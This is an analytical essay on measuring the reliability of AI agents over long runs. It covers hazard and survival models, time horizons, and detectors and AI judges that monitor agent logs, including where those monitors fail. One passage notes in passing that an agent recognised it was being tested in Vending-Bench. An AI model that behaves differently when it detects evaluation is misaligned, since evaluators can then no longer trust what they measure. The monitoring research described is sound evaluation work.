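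Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that established reliability methods still apply to AI, but that engineers have to reinterpret terms such as exposure and repair. Exposure is the amount of use during which something could have failed. In Californian road tests of self-driving cars, the ranking of companies by how often their cars left autonomous mode changed when those counts were divided by miles driven. For agents, the unit might be hours of work or tool calls. If an agent breaks down twice in a six-hour run but spends five of those hours rightly waiting for deliveries, it fails once every three hours of elapsed time, but once every half hour of work.

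Repairing an agent might mean retraining its model or restricting what it may do. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence gathered before such a repair, or before a change of prompt or tool, may no longer be valid. A 30-day average that includes a switch to a new model therefore combines results from two different agents.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

Most SRE indicators don't measure whether an answer was right. Google says that correctness matters for every system but is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility. With agents, correctness is often the main concern, and judging it may take weeks or require professional judgement.

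*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) argues that averages are especially misleading in this situation. An agent with 87% mean accuracy may be dependable on routine cases but fail unpredictably on the difficult ones that carry most of the risk. The researchers tested a monitoring system on 220 runs of an agent that processed made-up audit documents, some with deliberate errors. The monitors consistently found a faulty connection between parts of the agent system, but couldn't distinguish the documents with errors from the clean ones because the agent system's defects hid the difference.

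The monitoring system also sorted its findings by severity, sending 243 to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking. Boston and colleagues present this as a 43-fold reduction in review work. The sorting saves labour, but the monitors couldn't recognise the planted errors, so the reviewers may not have received the right cases.

For data jobs with no known right answer, Google suggests either sending test accounts with known results through the real system or checking past work against a target, such as no more than 0.1% of invoices wrong per quarter. A company could likewise give an agent some tasks with known answers and audit a random sample of the rest. The tasks with known answers are the weaker check. Hauer and colleagues report that years of effort had not produced artificial requests that fully represented real use of Google's applications. An agent may also recognise a test, as Claude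 Fable 5.2 did in Vending-Bench.

Existing proposals for agent objectives don't remove this difficulty. *AgentSLA* (2025) offers a formal language for writing service agreements about agents. It also proposes a list of qualities to measure, because no agreed list existed. *The CASE Framework* (2026) includes decision quality, faithful completion of tasks and cost per operation in an agent's reliability. Of these, only cost is easy to measure directly.

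### Few runs and lower targets

Burn-rate alerts depend on a steady flow of events. In Google's example, a service has ten requests an hour and a 99.9% objective, so one failed request uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget. Many agents complete far fewer tasks an hour and have lower targets.

Suppose a company's agent finishes about 200 runs a month, with an objective of 95% successful runs. If only one run finishes in an hour and it fails, the failure rate for that hour is 100%, or 20 times the allowed 5%. This burn rate of 20 exceeds the alert threshold of 14.4, so almost every failure would page an engineer. If the company lowers the objective to 90%, the burn rate can't exceed 10, and the same alert can never go off, even if every run fails. The company would need other thresholds and longer windows, which would delay warnings.

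Google also suggests combining several small services into one group for monitoring. The group has more events to measure, but a complete failure of one member may be too small to notice in the combined figures. A company that pooled ten agents would bring back the averaging problem it was trying to solve.

Spending is easier to monitor because it accumulates throughout a run and nobody has to judge whether the work was good. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, though Khan doesn't claim that the collection shows how common overruns are. Khan notes that a retry loop costing a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. If an agent has $50 for a ten-hour run and spends $5 in the first ten minutes, it is spending six times as fast as the budget allows, a burn rate of 6. The cause may be a loop or an expensive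 but necessary start, so someone should check the log. A spending alert would miss an idle agent, because idling costs almost nothing. To catch that, the company would have to track the time since the agent last completed something checkable.

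## Measures that keep the time dimension

Some studies of agents over time compare short tasks with long ones, and others compare the early and late parts of a single run. A company choosing an agent for week-long jobs needs the first comparison, while someone deciding whether to check on an agent partway through a run needs the second. Both are often plotted as a curve that falls with time, and several analyses have mistaken the first kind of curve for the second.

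### Time horizons compare different tasks

METR's time horizon compares tasks. For each agent, METR fits this curve to the results:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/t_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs for a task, $S(t)$ is the agent's predicted chance of success, $t_{50}$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Each run contributes only a pass or a fail, so an agent that got stuck in the first minute counts the same as one that got stuck just before the end.

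In November, METR published its latest time-horizon update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, or time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also added open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. A long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't guarantee success on long tasks that need judgement.

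The horizon is also less precise than a single number makes it look. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

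### Measures within one run

To see what happens inside a run, evaluators need a series of results instead of one. Let $x_i$ be the useful work an agent does in period $i$, which could be a day, an hour or a step. The progress curve is the running total:

$$P(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}x_i$$

A flat stretch of the curve may be a stall, and a drop means the agent has undone or damaged something. The worst window is the least work the agent does in any $w$ periods in a row:

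$$W(w)=\min_{s}\,\bigl[P(s+w)-P(s)\bigr]$$

Google's windowed user-uptime can be adapted to agents by measuring work done instead of availability. The longest gap is the largest number of consecutive periods without useful work, excluding periods when the agent was right to wait. The time to first breakdown is measured from the start of the run, and the recovery time is measured from the start of a breakdown until the agent returns to useful work.

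The table applies four measures to agents A, B and C, which all earned 2,000 dollars in 100 days.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of productive days | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Longest gap | 0 days | 60 days | 5 days |
| Worst 20-day window | 400 dollars | 0 dollars | 375 dollars |
| Recovery time | None needed | Not observed | 5 days |

The worst-window score depends on the window's length. With a five-day window, B and C both score zero, and with a 100-day window, all three agents score 2,000 dollars. A 20-day window separates B from C because it is longer than C's stalls but shorter than B's. Evaluators who don't know in advance how long breakdowns last should report scores for more than one window length.

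Time to first breakdown would rank B above C, because C first stalled on day 21 and B on day 41. B also broke down less often, once in 40 working days against once in every 20 for C. But C returned to work each time, while B did not return during the test. Averaging only the observed recoveries would give a recovery time of five days across the three agents and leave out B's breakdown, which was by far the most damaging.

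### Survival and hazard

With many runs, evaluators can also estimate how the risk of a breakdown changes as a run goes on. Let $T$ be the period in which the first breakdown begins. The survival function $S(t)$ is the chance that a run gets past period $t$ without one, and the hazard rate $\lambda(t)$ is the chance that the first breakdown begins in period $t$, given that none has begun before:

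$$S(t)=\Pr(T>t)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1-\lambda(i)\bigr)$$

Suppose 10 out of 100 runs break down in the first hour, and 9 of the remaining 90 break down in the second. Fewer runs broke down in the second hour, but the hazard was 10% in both hours.

Whether the hazard rises or falls during a run affects how people should manage an agent. If it rises, saving the work and restarting every few hours may help. If it falls, an agent that has already worked well for a day is safer than a new one, and supervision is most useful near the start. If it stays constant, the risk of a breakdown doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running, so restarting makes no difference.

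### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard for each minute of human time that a task requires. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/t_{50}}$$

Each agent has a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord explained this by supposing that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task.

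Under the constant-hazard model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5\approx 0.32$ of its half-life, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered that close enough given the noise in the data. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while under a constant hazard they would be about three times shorter.

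Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

The scale $s$ sets how long tasks can be before success becomes unlikely. The hazard is constant if the shape $\kappa$ is 1, falls if it is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis because of this result. METR's four-to-six-fold gap fits the new curve well, since it corresponds to a $\kappa$ between about 0.63 and 0.82.

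The choice of curve matters most for jobs that need high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of nearly nine minutes if its hazard were constant, but only on tasks of about 31 seconds if $\kappa$ were 0.6. The data don't show which curve is right, because the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty.

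### Correlated errors

The half-life model is simple partly because it assumes that subtasks fail independently. Suppose an agent gets one step in ten wrong on ten-step tasks. If the errors are independent, 35% of runs contain none ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$). If all the errors fall in one-tenth of the runs, 90% contain none, although the average error rate is the same. The terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled were between these two cases, as fewer of them contained a mistake than a constant risk per step would predict. When errors cluster, assuming a constant risk per step overstates how many runs contain errors and understates how many errors each of those runs contains.

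The model also does not account for recovery. In the software tasks studied by Rahman and colleagues, agents usually succeeded despite a mistake, so a survival curve for first mistakes would look far worse than one for final failures. Researchers who publish either curve need to say which event ends "survival".

### Why a falling curve may not mean safer runs

Ord and Hamilton both interpreted $\kappa$ as describing what happens during a task. But the same curve can appear just because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% risk of failure per hour on half its tasks and a constant 50% risk on the other half. In the first hour, the average risk is 25.5%. After five hours, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average risk has dropped to 2.6% even though no run has become safer.

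Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these cases. In a simulation where each task had a constant hazard and only difficulty varied, fitting the Weibull curve gave a $\kappa$ of 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard.

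Repeating each task helps because runs of the same task share its difficulty. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row on a task as to succeed once on an equally risky task twice as long. So if long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, pass^2 on one-hour tasks should match pass@1 on two-hour tasks. A higher pass^2 suggests that the hazard rises during a task, and a lower one suggests that it falls. Zhao cites a parallel analysis that used METR's repeated runs to correct for difficulty and found values of $\kappa$ above 1, so the data that seemed to show the hazard falling during a task may instead show it rising.

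Even this correction assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of arithmetic, in which each number depends on the one before:

$$x_k=a_kx_{k-1}+b_k$$

Each problem had a short version of 24 steps and a long version of 48, with the same first 24 steps in both. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap of 31.5 percentage points between chains of 48 and 96 steps. When Zhao separated the possible causes for Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little from having to produce more answers.

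Zhao also compared the two halves of the long runs. If the hazard on each problem had stayed constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The actual share was 49.5 percentage points lower, so the hazard rose considerably in the second half. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, and the size of the effect may be very different for agents. But the comparison is well suited to agent research because it needs only a check halfway through each run and doesn't rely on different tasks being equally hard.

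*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), another controlled study, gives some support to Ord's original curve. It compares nine models on tasks of increasing length and finds that a constant risk per step fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed. The decline was steepest on a cipher task, where one early wrong edit ruins every later step. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the task as well as the agent, and an estimate from one set of tasks may not hold for another. Like METR's curve, the study compares success at different task lengths, so it can't show when within a run the risk was highest.

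### Runs that stop too soon

A run that hits its step limit without breaking down might have broken down at the next step or never. Statisticians call this censoring, because observation ended before a breakdown occurred. Counting such runs as free of breakdowns or leaving them out gives misleading results.

In a hypothetical set of ten runs with a limit of 100 steps, one breaks down at step 20, another at step 40 and a third at step 80. Four finish their tasks at step 30, two run out of money at step 50 and one reaches the limit. Seven of the ten have no observed breakdown, which suggests a survival rate of 70%. But only two runs are still going at step 80, and one of them breaks down there.

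The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, counts each run only for as long as someone could observe it. If $n_i$ runs are still going just before step $t_i$ and $d_i$ of them break down at that step, then

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

In the example, $\hat S(80)=\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{1}{2}=0.36$. A run that continues past step 80 has an estimated 36% chance of reaching that step without a breakdown, about half of what the simple count suggests. The estimate is very rough because it is based on only three breakdowns. A constant-hazard estimate instead divides the three breakdowns by the 460 steps in which a first breakdown could have occurred, giving a hazard of about 0.65% per step and a half-life of about 106 steps.

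Both calculations assume that runs that ended early would have been no more likely to break down later than those that continued. This assumption is doubtful when a spending limit ends runs, because an agent in an expensive loop uses up its budget sooner, and the limit may therefore remove the runs that were already going wrong. Evaluators should record why each run ended and treat a forced stop during a loop as a breakdown.

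Censoring also affects the human times behind METR's horizons, because a person who gives up on a task after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish it. METR left failed human attempts out of its estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but it acknowledges that including them as censored times would make the tasks look longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated trend is much more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves.

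### Four reliability metrics across task lengths

In April 2026, Khanal and colleagues published one of the largest attempts to measure how agents' reliability changes with duration. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. Four metrics summarize the results:

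- The reliability decay curve gives pass^k for each group of tasks $d$, or $d\mapsto\text{pass}^k(d)$.
- The variance amplification factor divides the variance of success rates on long tasks by the variance on short ones, or $\text{VAF}=\sigma^2_{\text{long}}/\sigma^2_{\text{short}}$.
- The graceful degradation score is ordinary partial credit, the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i m_i$ over a task's subtasks.
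- The meltdown onset point is the step at which their test of tool-call entropy first detects a meltdown.

The first three measures compare end-of-run results across tasks of different lengths, and only the fourth uses data from during a run.

In the standard scaffold, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8% and then 50.5% on the next two groups, and was 52.1% on the longest. The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. Partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person about as long needed 15 to 25. The model rankings also changed, with GLM-4.5 Air dropping from first on the shortest tasks (94.9%) to fourth on the longest (66.7%). A second scaffold, which let agents keep notes,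 didn't improve any model's partial-credit score on the two longest groups of tasks.

Only two of the ten models that Khanal and colleagues tested lost reliability faster than a constant risk per step would predict, although they conclude that reliability does fall faster. They treat the 30-minute-to-2-hour tasks as about four times as long as the shortest, so under a constant risk, the success rate on these tasks would be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. They attribute the faster decline to positively correlated errors, but this doesn't fit because, at the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more runs error-free, as the ten-step example shows.

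The variance factor adds little information beyond the pass rates. It ranges from 0.26 for the weakest model to 2.60 for MiniMax M2.5. Khanal and colleagues interpret high values as a sign of capability, but a strong model gets a high factor mainly because it had few failures on short tasks. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half and small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. MiniMax's success rate was 93.9% on the two shorter groups and 83.2% on the two longer ones, so this formula alone gives a long-to-short variance ratio of 2.4. For Qwen3 32B, it gives 1.26, which matches the published figure.

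On the longest tasks, the detector reported meltdowns in 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% by MiniMax, the two models with the highest partial-credit scores, typically starting around steps 17 and 24 respectively. Seven of the other eight models had no detected meltdowns on those tasks. The detector misses loops on a single tool because they have zero entropy. The test software also cut repeated calls short, so the logs can't show how long a loop would have lasted or whether the agent would have escaped. Longer runs give the detector more chances to fire, so the share of runs with meltdowns could rise on long tasks even if the risk per step stayed the same. Dividing meltdowns by the number of steps observed would help separate the effect of run length from a change in the risk per step.

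Khanal and colleagues give the step limit as 50 in one place and 70 in another, so it isn't clear where observation ended. They estimated that the longest tasks could need 60 steps, so a limit of 50 would have stopped some agents while they were working correctly.

### Twelve measures of dependability

Rabanser and colleagues measured how dependable agents are when conditions stay the same or change slightly, rather than sorting tasks by length. They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times, and computed twelve metrics in four groups.

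| Group | Metrics | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Mean of outcomes, actions and resources |
| Robustness | Success despite tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Mean of the three |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity |

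Each robustness metric is an agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. Resource consistency is $e^{-\overline{CV}}$, where $\overline{CV}$ is the average relative spread of costs, time and similar quantities across runs. Calibration measures whether an agent that states 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time, and discrimination measures whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score reflects both.

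Over 24 months of model releases, these measures improved much less than accuracy did. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and their resource use was often unpredictable. The agents handled tool faults well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

The overall reliability score is the mean of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare, severe failures. An agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. This is sensible, but the safety score is still an average. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation (0.25) in 4%. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent would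 also need the number of violations at each severity level.

None of the twelve metrics records when something happened within a run. If an agent meets a tool fault, stalls for three hours and then succeeds, its fault robustness score is the same as if it had retried immediately. The delay would affect resource consistency only if it varied between runs.

### A minimal time-resolved report

Evaluators could fill the most important gaps in aggregate scores with about a page of extra results. They would first define progress, breakdowns and how long an agent could reasonably go without producing anything. For each run, they would then report its length, why it ended, and when each breakdown started and ended, marking any breakdown still under way when observation stopped. They should plot each run's progress separately, because averaging can hide stalls that happen at different times. Reporting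 the two or three worst windows and the longest stretch without output would make agents easier to compare. Evaluators should also list harmful actions separately, with the step at which each occurred.

The entry for Agent B might read: "Agent B earned 2,000 dollars in 100 days. It earned nothing from day 41 until the test ended on day 100, and no recovery was observed. Its worst 20-day window was 0 dollars." Most of this information is already in the log. The extra work is deciding what counts as progress, which is straightforward for a business that earns money every day.

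A survival curve is worth adding only if there are enough runs, and it should show how many were still going at each point. Five runs are too few, because even if none of them breaks down, the true breakdown rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. A list of the five results is then more informative than a curve.

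## Detecting a breakdown while the agent is running

To stop an agent while it is wasting money or damaging files, someone needs a detector, which is software that reads the log and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Detectors range from simple counters to AI models trained for the job. Researchers have tested most of them on finished runs, which is easier than deciding during a run whether to allow the next step.

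### Counting repeated calls

The simplest detectors check only the name of each tool the agent calls and the arguments it passes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a scaffold that turns each call into a short fingerprint, stores the last 20 and looks for matches. Its developers added this check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. The check catches such loops within three repetitions. An older safeguard, which counted repeated use of a tool regardless of the arguments, took many more steps to react.

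The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) waits longer to intervene. It inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing calls. Any change to the arguments resets the count, so an agent that alternates between two spellings of a missing file's name can continue until the step limit. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, stops a run after 25 steps by default, according to *The cognitive companion* (2026). This limit ends loops but also ends long runs that are going well.

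A reminder is sometimes enough to end a loop. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that processes DNA sequencing data and tended to repeat a tool call instead of finishing. Over six sessions, the scaffold sent 14 reminders to write a summary, and the loop ended after 12 of them. These loops were fairly easy to break because the agent mostly needed to be told that it could stop.

Counting repeated actions can't catch a breakdown in which nothing repeats, such as when an agent looks up one customer and then gives up. Naagarajan and Streif looked for repeated tool calls and repeated switches between the same tools in 660 customer-service runs, and found some repetition in 27% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones.

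### Comparing what the steps produce

When an agent repeats a loop in different words, a detector has to compare the content of its outputs to catch the repetition. George and colleagues built a detector that first looks for sequences of at least three calls that recur unusually often within a run. If it finds one, it converts the outputs of related steps into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and raises an alert if two outputs are too similar.

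They tested the detector on 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant, 57 of which they had labelled as bad cycles. The search for repeated sequences caught 50 of the 57 but also flagged about 114 healthy runs. Comparing outputs caught 52, with 267 false alarms. The two stages together caught 49, with about 30 false alarms, which gives a recall of 86% (the share of real cases caught) and a precision of 62% (the share of alerts that were real).

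Its 98% accuracy is less impressive, because a detector that never raised an alert would have been right 96% of the time. George and colleagues also reported results using the thresholds that worked best on these same runs, so the detector would probably make more mistakes in a new application.

Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt the method from its description and tried it on their customer-service runs. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The cycle detector scored 0.67, and counting the steps in each run scored 0.72.

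### Comparing a run with normal ones

Another approach is to learn what normal runs look like and flag the exceptions. Pathak and colleagues described each run with 16 features, such as its duration and the number of steps, tools and tokens. Their data came from a stock-market assistant (1,804 normal runs and 2,921 anomalous) and a research-writing assistant (321 normal and 573 anomalous). XGBoost, which learns decision trees from labelled examples, correctly classified 98% of the stock-market test runs and 95% of the research-writing ones. SVDD, which is trained only on normal runs and fits a boundary around them, classified 96% and 90% correctly.

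These are the highest figures for any detector here, but the labels make the task easy. Any repeated use of an agent or tool counts as an anomaly, and the detector's inputs included the total number of steps and the number of different steps, so the label could partly be found by subtraction. More than 60% of the runs were also anomalous, far more than a working product could tolerate. Of 438 anomalous stock-market runs in the test, XGBoost missed 13. Such misses tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without a repeat or an error, and they are the closest examples in the data to a silent failure.

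Naagarajan and Streif compare runs using the agent's activations, the numbers inside the language model as it decides what to do next. Their detector needs no examples of failure. If $h_t$ is the list of $d$ activations just before step $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation in past successful runs, the step's distance from normal is

$$z_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left\lVert\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert$$

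A run's score is its largest $z_t$, so a single very unusual step is enough to give the whole run a high score. The detector raises an alert if the score is higher than those of 90% of past successful runs.

Comparing activations gave an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.72 for counting steps and 0.55 for a similar comparison of the run's text. The text comparison missed the run with the made-up order number because the request read like any other, even though the activations were unusual. On runs without tool errors, which are the hardest to catch, the AUROC for the activation comparison fell to 0.62.

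This method requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. It also needs enough successful runs to define "normal", and a new reference whenever the agent changes. The agent in the main test, built on the small Llama 3.1 8B model, succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, so the result may not carry over to agents that usually succeed.

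### AI judges

A more common method is to give the log to a language model and ask whether the run went wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges of 1,000 runs, in which people had labelled 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, agreed with the human label on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first harmful step or reported that there was none.

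The judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely often marked neutral or harmful steps as helpful. They had the most trouble with neutral steps. The value of a search may depend on what the agent does with the results ten steps later, so a judge that reads one step at a time can't always tell whether the search was worthwhile.

Most of those runs were short, averaging between 3 and 16 steps depending on the task and outcome. TRAVERSE, a harder benchmark from Rahman and colleagues, has 1,423 runs drawn from the logs they had labelled. Six leading models from earlier in 2026 had to find the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, with 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal (computer-use) runs, with 32.3%. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% on the much shorter biology runs, but only 38 of those contained a mistake.

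The judges often came close. GPT-5.5 named a step within three steps of the right one in 48.7% of the software runs. That may be accurate enough for a developer who will read the surrounding log anyway, but not for a system that has to undo the right action automatically.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges are much better at detecting whether a run contains a mistake than at locating it. The table shows how often each judge flagged runs with a mistake and runs without one. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, so they are approximate.

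| Judge | Runs with a mistake flagged, software | Runs with a mistake flagged, terminal | Clean runs flagged, software | Clean runs flagged, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 97% | 48% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 93% | 34% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 92% | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 98% | 55% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 92% | 39% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 74% | 84% | 54% | 62% |

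On terminal tasks, all six judges flagged at least half of the clean runs. The published scores hide this because they use F1, which combines precision and recall and ignores clean runs that a judge correctly leaves alone. Three-quarters of the terminal runs contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of 86%, and the best judge scored 88%. On software runs, flagging everything would score 67.5%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, with 69.9%. These judges weren't good at detecting mistakes, though detecting them may still be easier than locating them. The test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

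Checks that agents write for themselves, by contrast, raise too few alarms. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examined programs that agents had improved to high scores, along with the checks the agents had written to detect later failures. The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52% and 55% of failures in two video games, 64% in a task of adjusting a service's computing capacity, and 89% in AppWorld, a test involving everyday apps.

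### Verifiers trained on mistakes

A verifier is a model trained specifically to check work. Training one takes many examples of mistakes, which are expensive to label by hand. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created the examples instead. They took successful runs, inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model write the rest of the run as if the error had really happened. Some errors made the task fail, while others added pointless detours or made the agent carry on when the task was finished or impossible. The data set has 63,484 runs, half of them with an inserted error.

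Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 90% of the data. On the remaining 10%, the model had an F1 of 81.8% (averaged over normal and faulty runs) and located the error 53.75% of the time. Four small models without this training located it less than 10% of the time. When they left tasks in simulated physical environments out of the training, the trained model located 38% of the errors in those tasks, compared with 53% when the training included them.

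The location score counts an answer only if the model names the right step and its description of the error resembles the actual error. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models had scored about 71.5% on step number alone, often without identifying what was wrong. This suggests that models can partly guess where errors were inserted. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than those an agent makes naturally.

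Rahman and colleagues used natural mistakes to train Scout, which is also based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave Gemini 3 Flash human labels that marked steps as right or wrong without reasons, had it write an explanation of each step, and kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels exactly. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations for 1,904 software and terminal runs.

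It then practised by reinforcement learning. For each run, Scout wrote four analyses, and the training made it more likely to produce the better-scoring ones. For a run containing a mistake, the reward was

$$r=0.7\,R_cR_i+0.3\,v$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout marked correct, $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps it marked wrong, and $v$ is 1 if its verdict on the whole run was right. The product matters because most steps are correct. If the reward used the average of $R_c$ and $R_i$, Scout could earn half of it by approving every step. Under the product, approving every step earns nothing. The last term gives some reward for sensing that a run went wrong before Scout has learned to find the place. For a clean run, the first term is 0.7 if Scout approves every step and 0 otherwise.

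Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges, even in biology, a subject that was not in its training data. They also used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software repairs) and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the biology tasks. When they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose instead, the success rate was 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench.

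The gain on terminal tasks is large, but it amounts to only seven or eight extra tasks out of 89. Scout's training runs came from the same benchmark families as the terminal and software tests, and may have included some of the same tasks. The biology test doesn't have this problem, and its gain is smaller. In all three tests, Scout chose among attempts the agent had already finished and did not rescue any run in progress.

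### A rule that reads nothing

Naagarajan and Streif argue that nobody can judge an accuracy such as 27% or 54% at finding the step where a run went wrong without knowing how well a guess based on position alone would do. Their data, SILENT-Bench, come from agents that handle airline and retail requests. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. It beat every detector they tried on those sets, including GPT-4o as a judge.

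The rule works because most of these failures are omissions, which Naagarajan and Streif label at the point where the agent gave up, nearly always the end of the run. Their replay test found a harmful action in only 66 of 596 failures. Among failures with such an action, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing, which is right 42.5% of the time because these runs are so short.

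Their remedy is to report a detector's accuracy minus that of the best positional rule:

$$L=\text{Acc}-A_{\text{pos}}$$

If a detector is right 90% of the time and the last-step rule is right 96% of the time on the same data, the detector's $L$ is −6 points. Subtracting the rule's accuracy is a sensible correction, but a judge with a negative score may still be able to read a log. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause of the failure, which is arguably a more useful answer. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy on one airline set rose from 41% to 85%, so much of the original gap came from disagreement over what "decisive step" meant.

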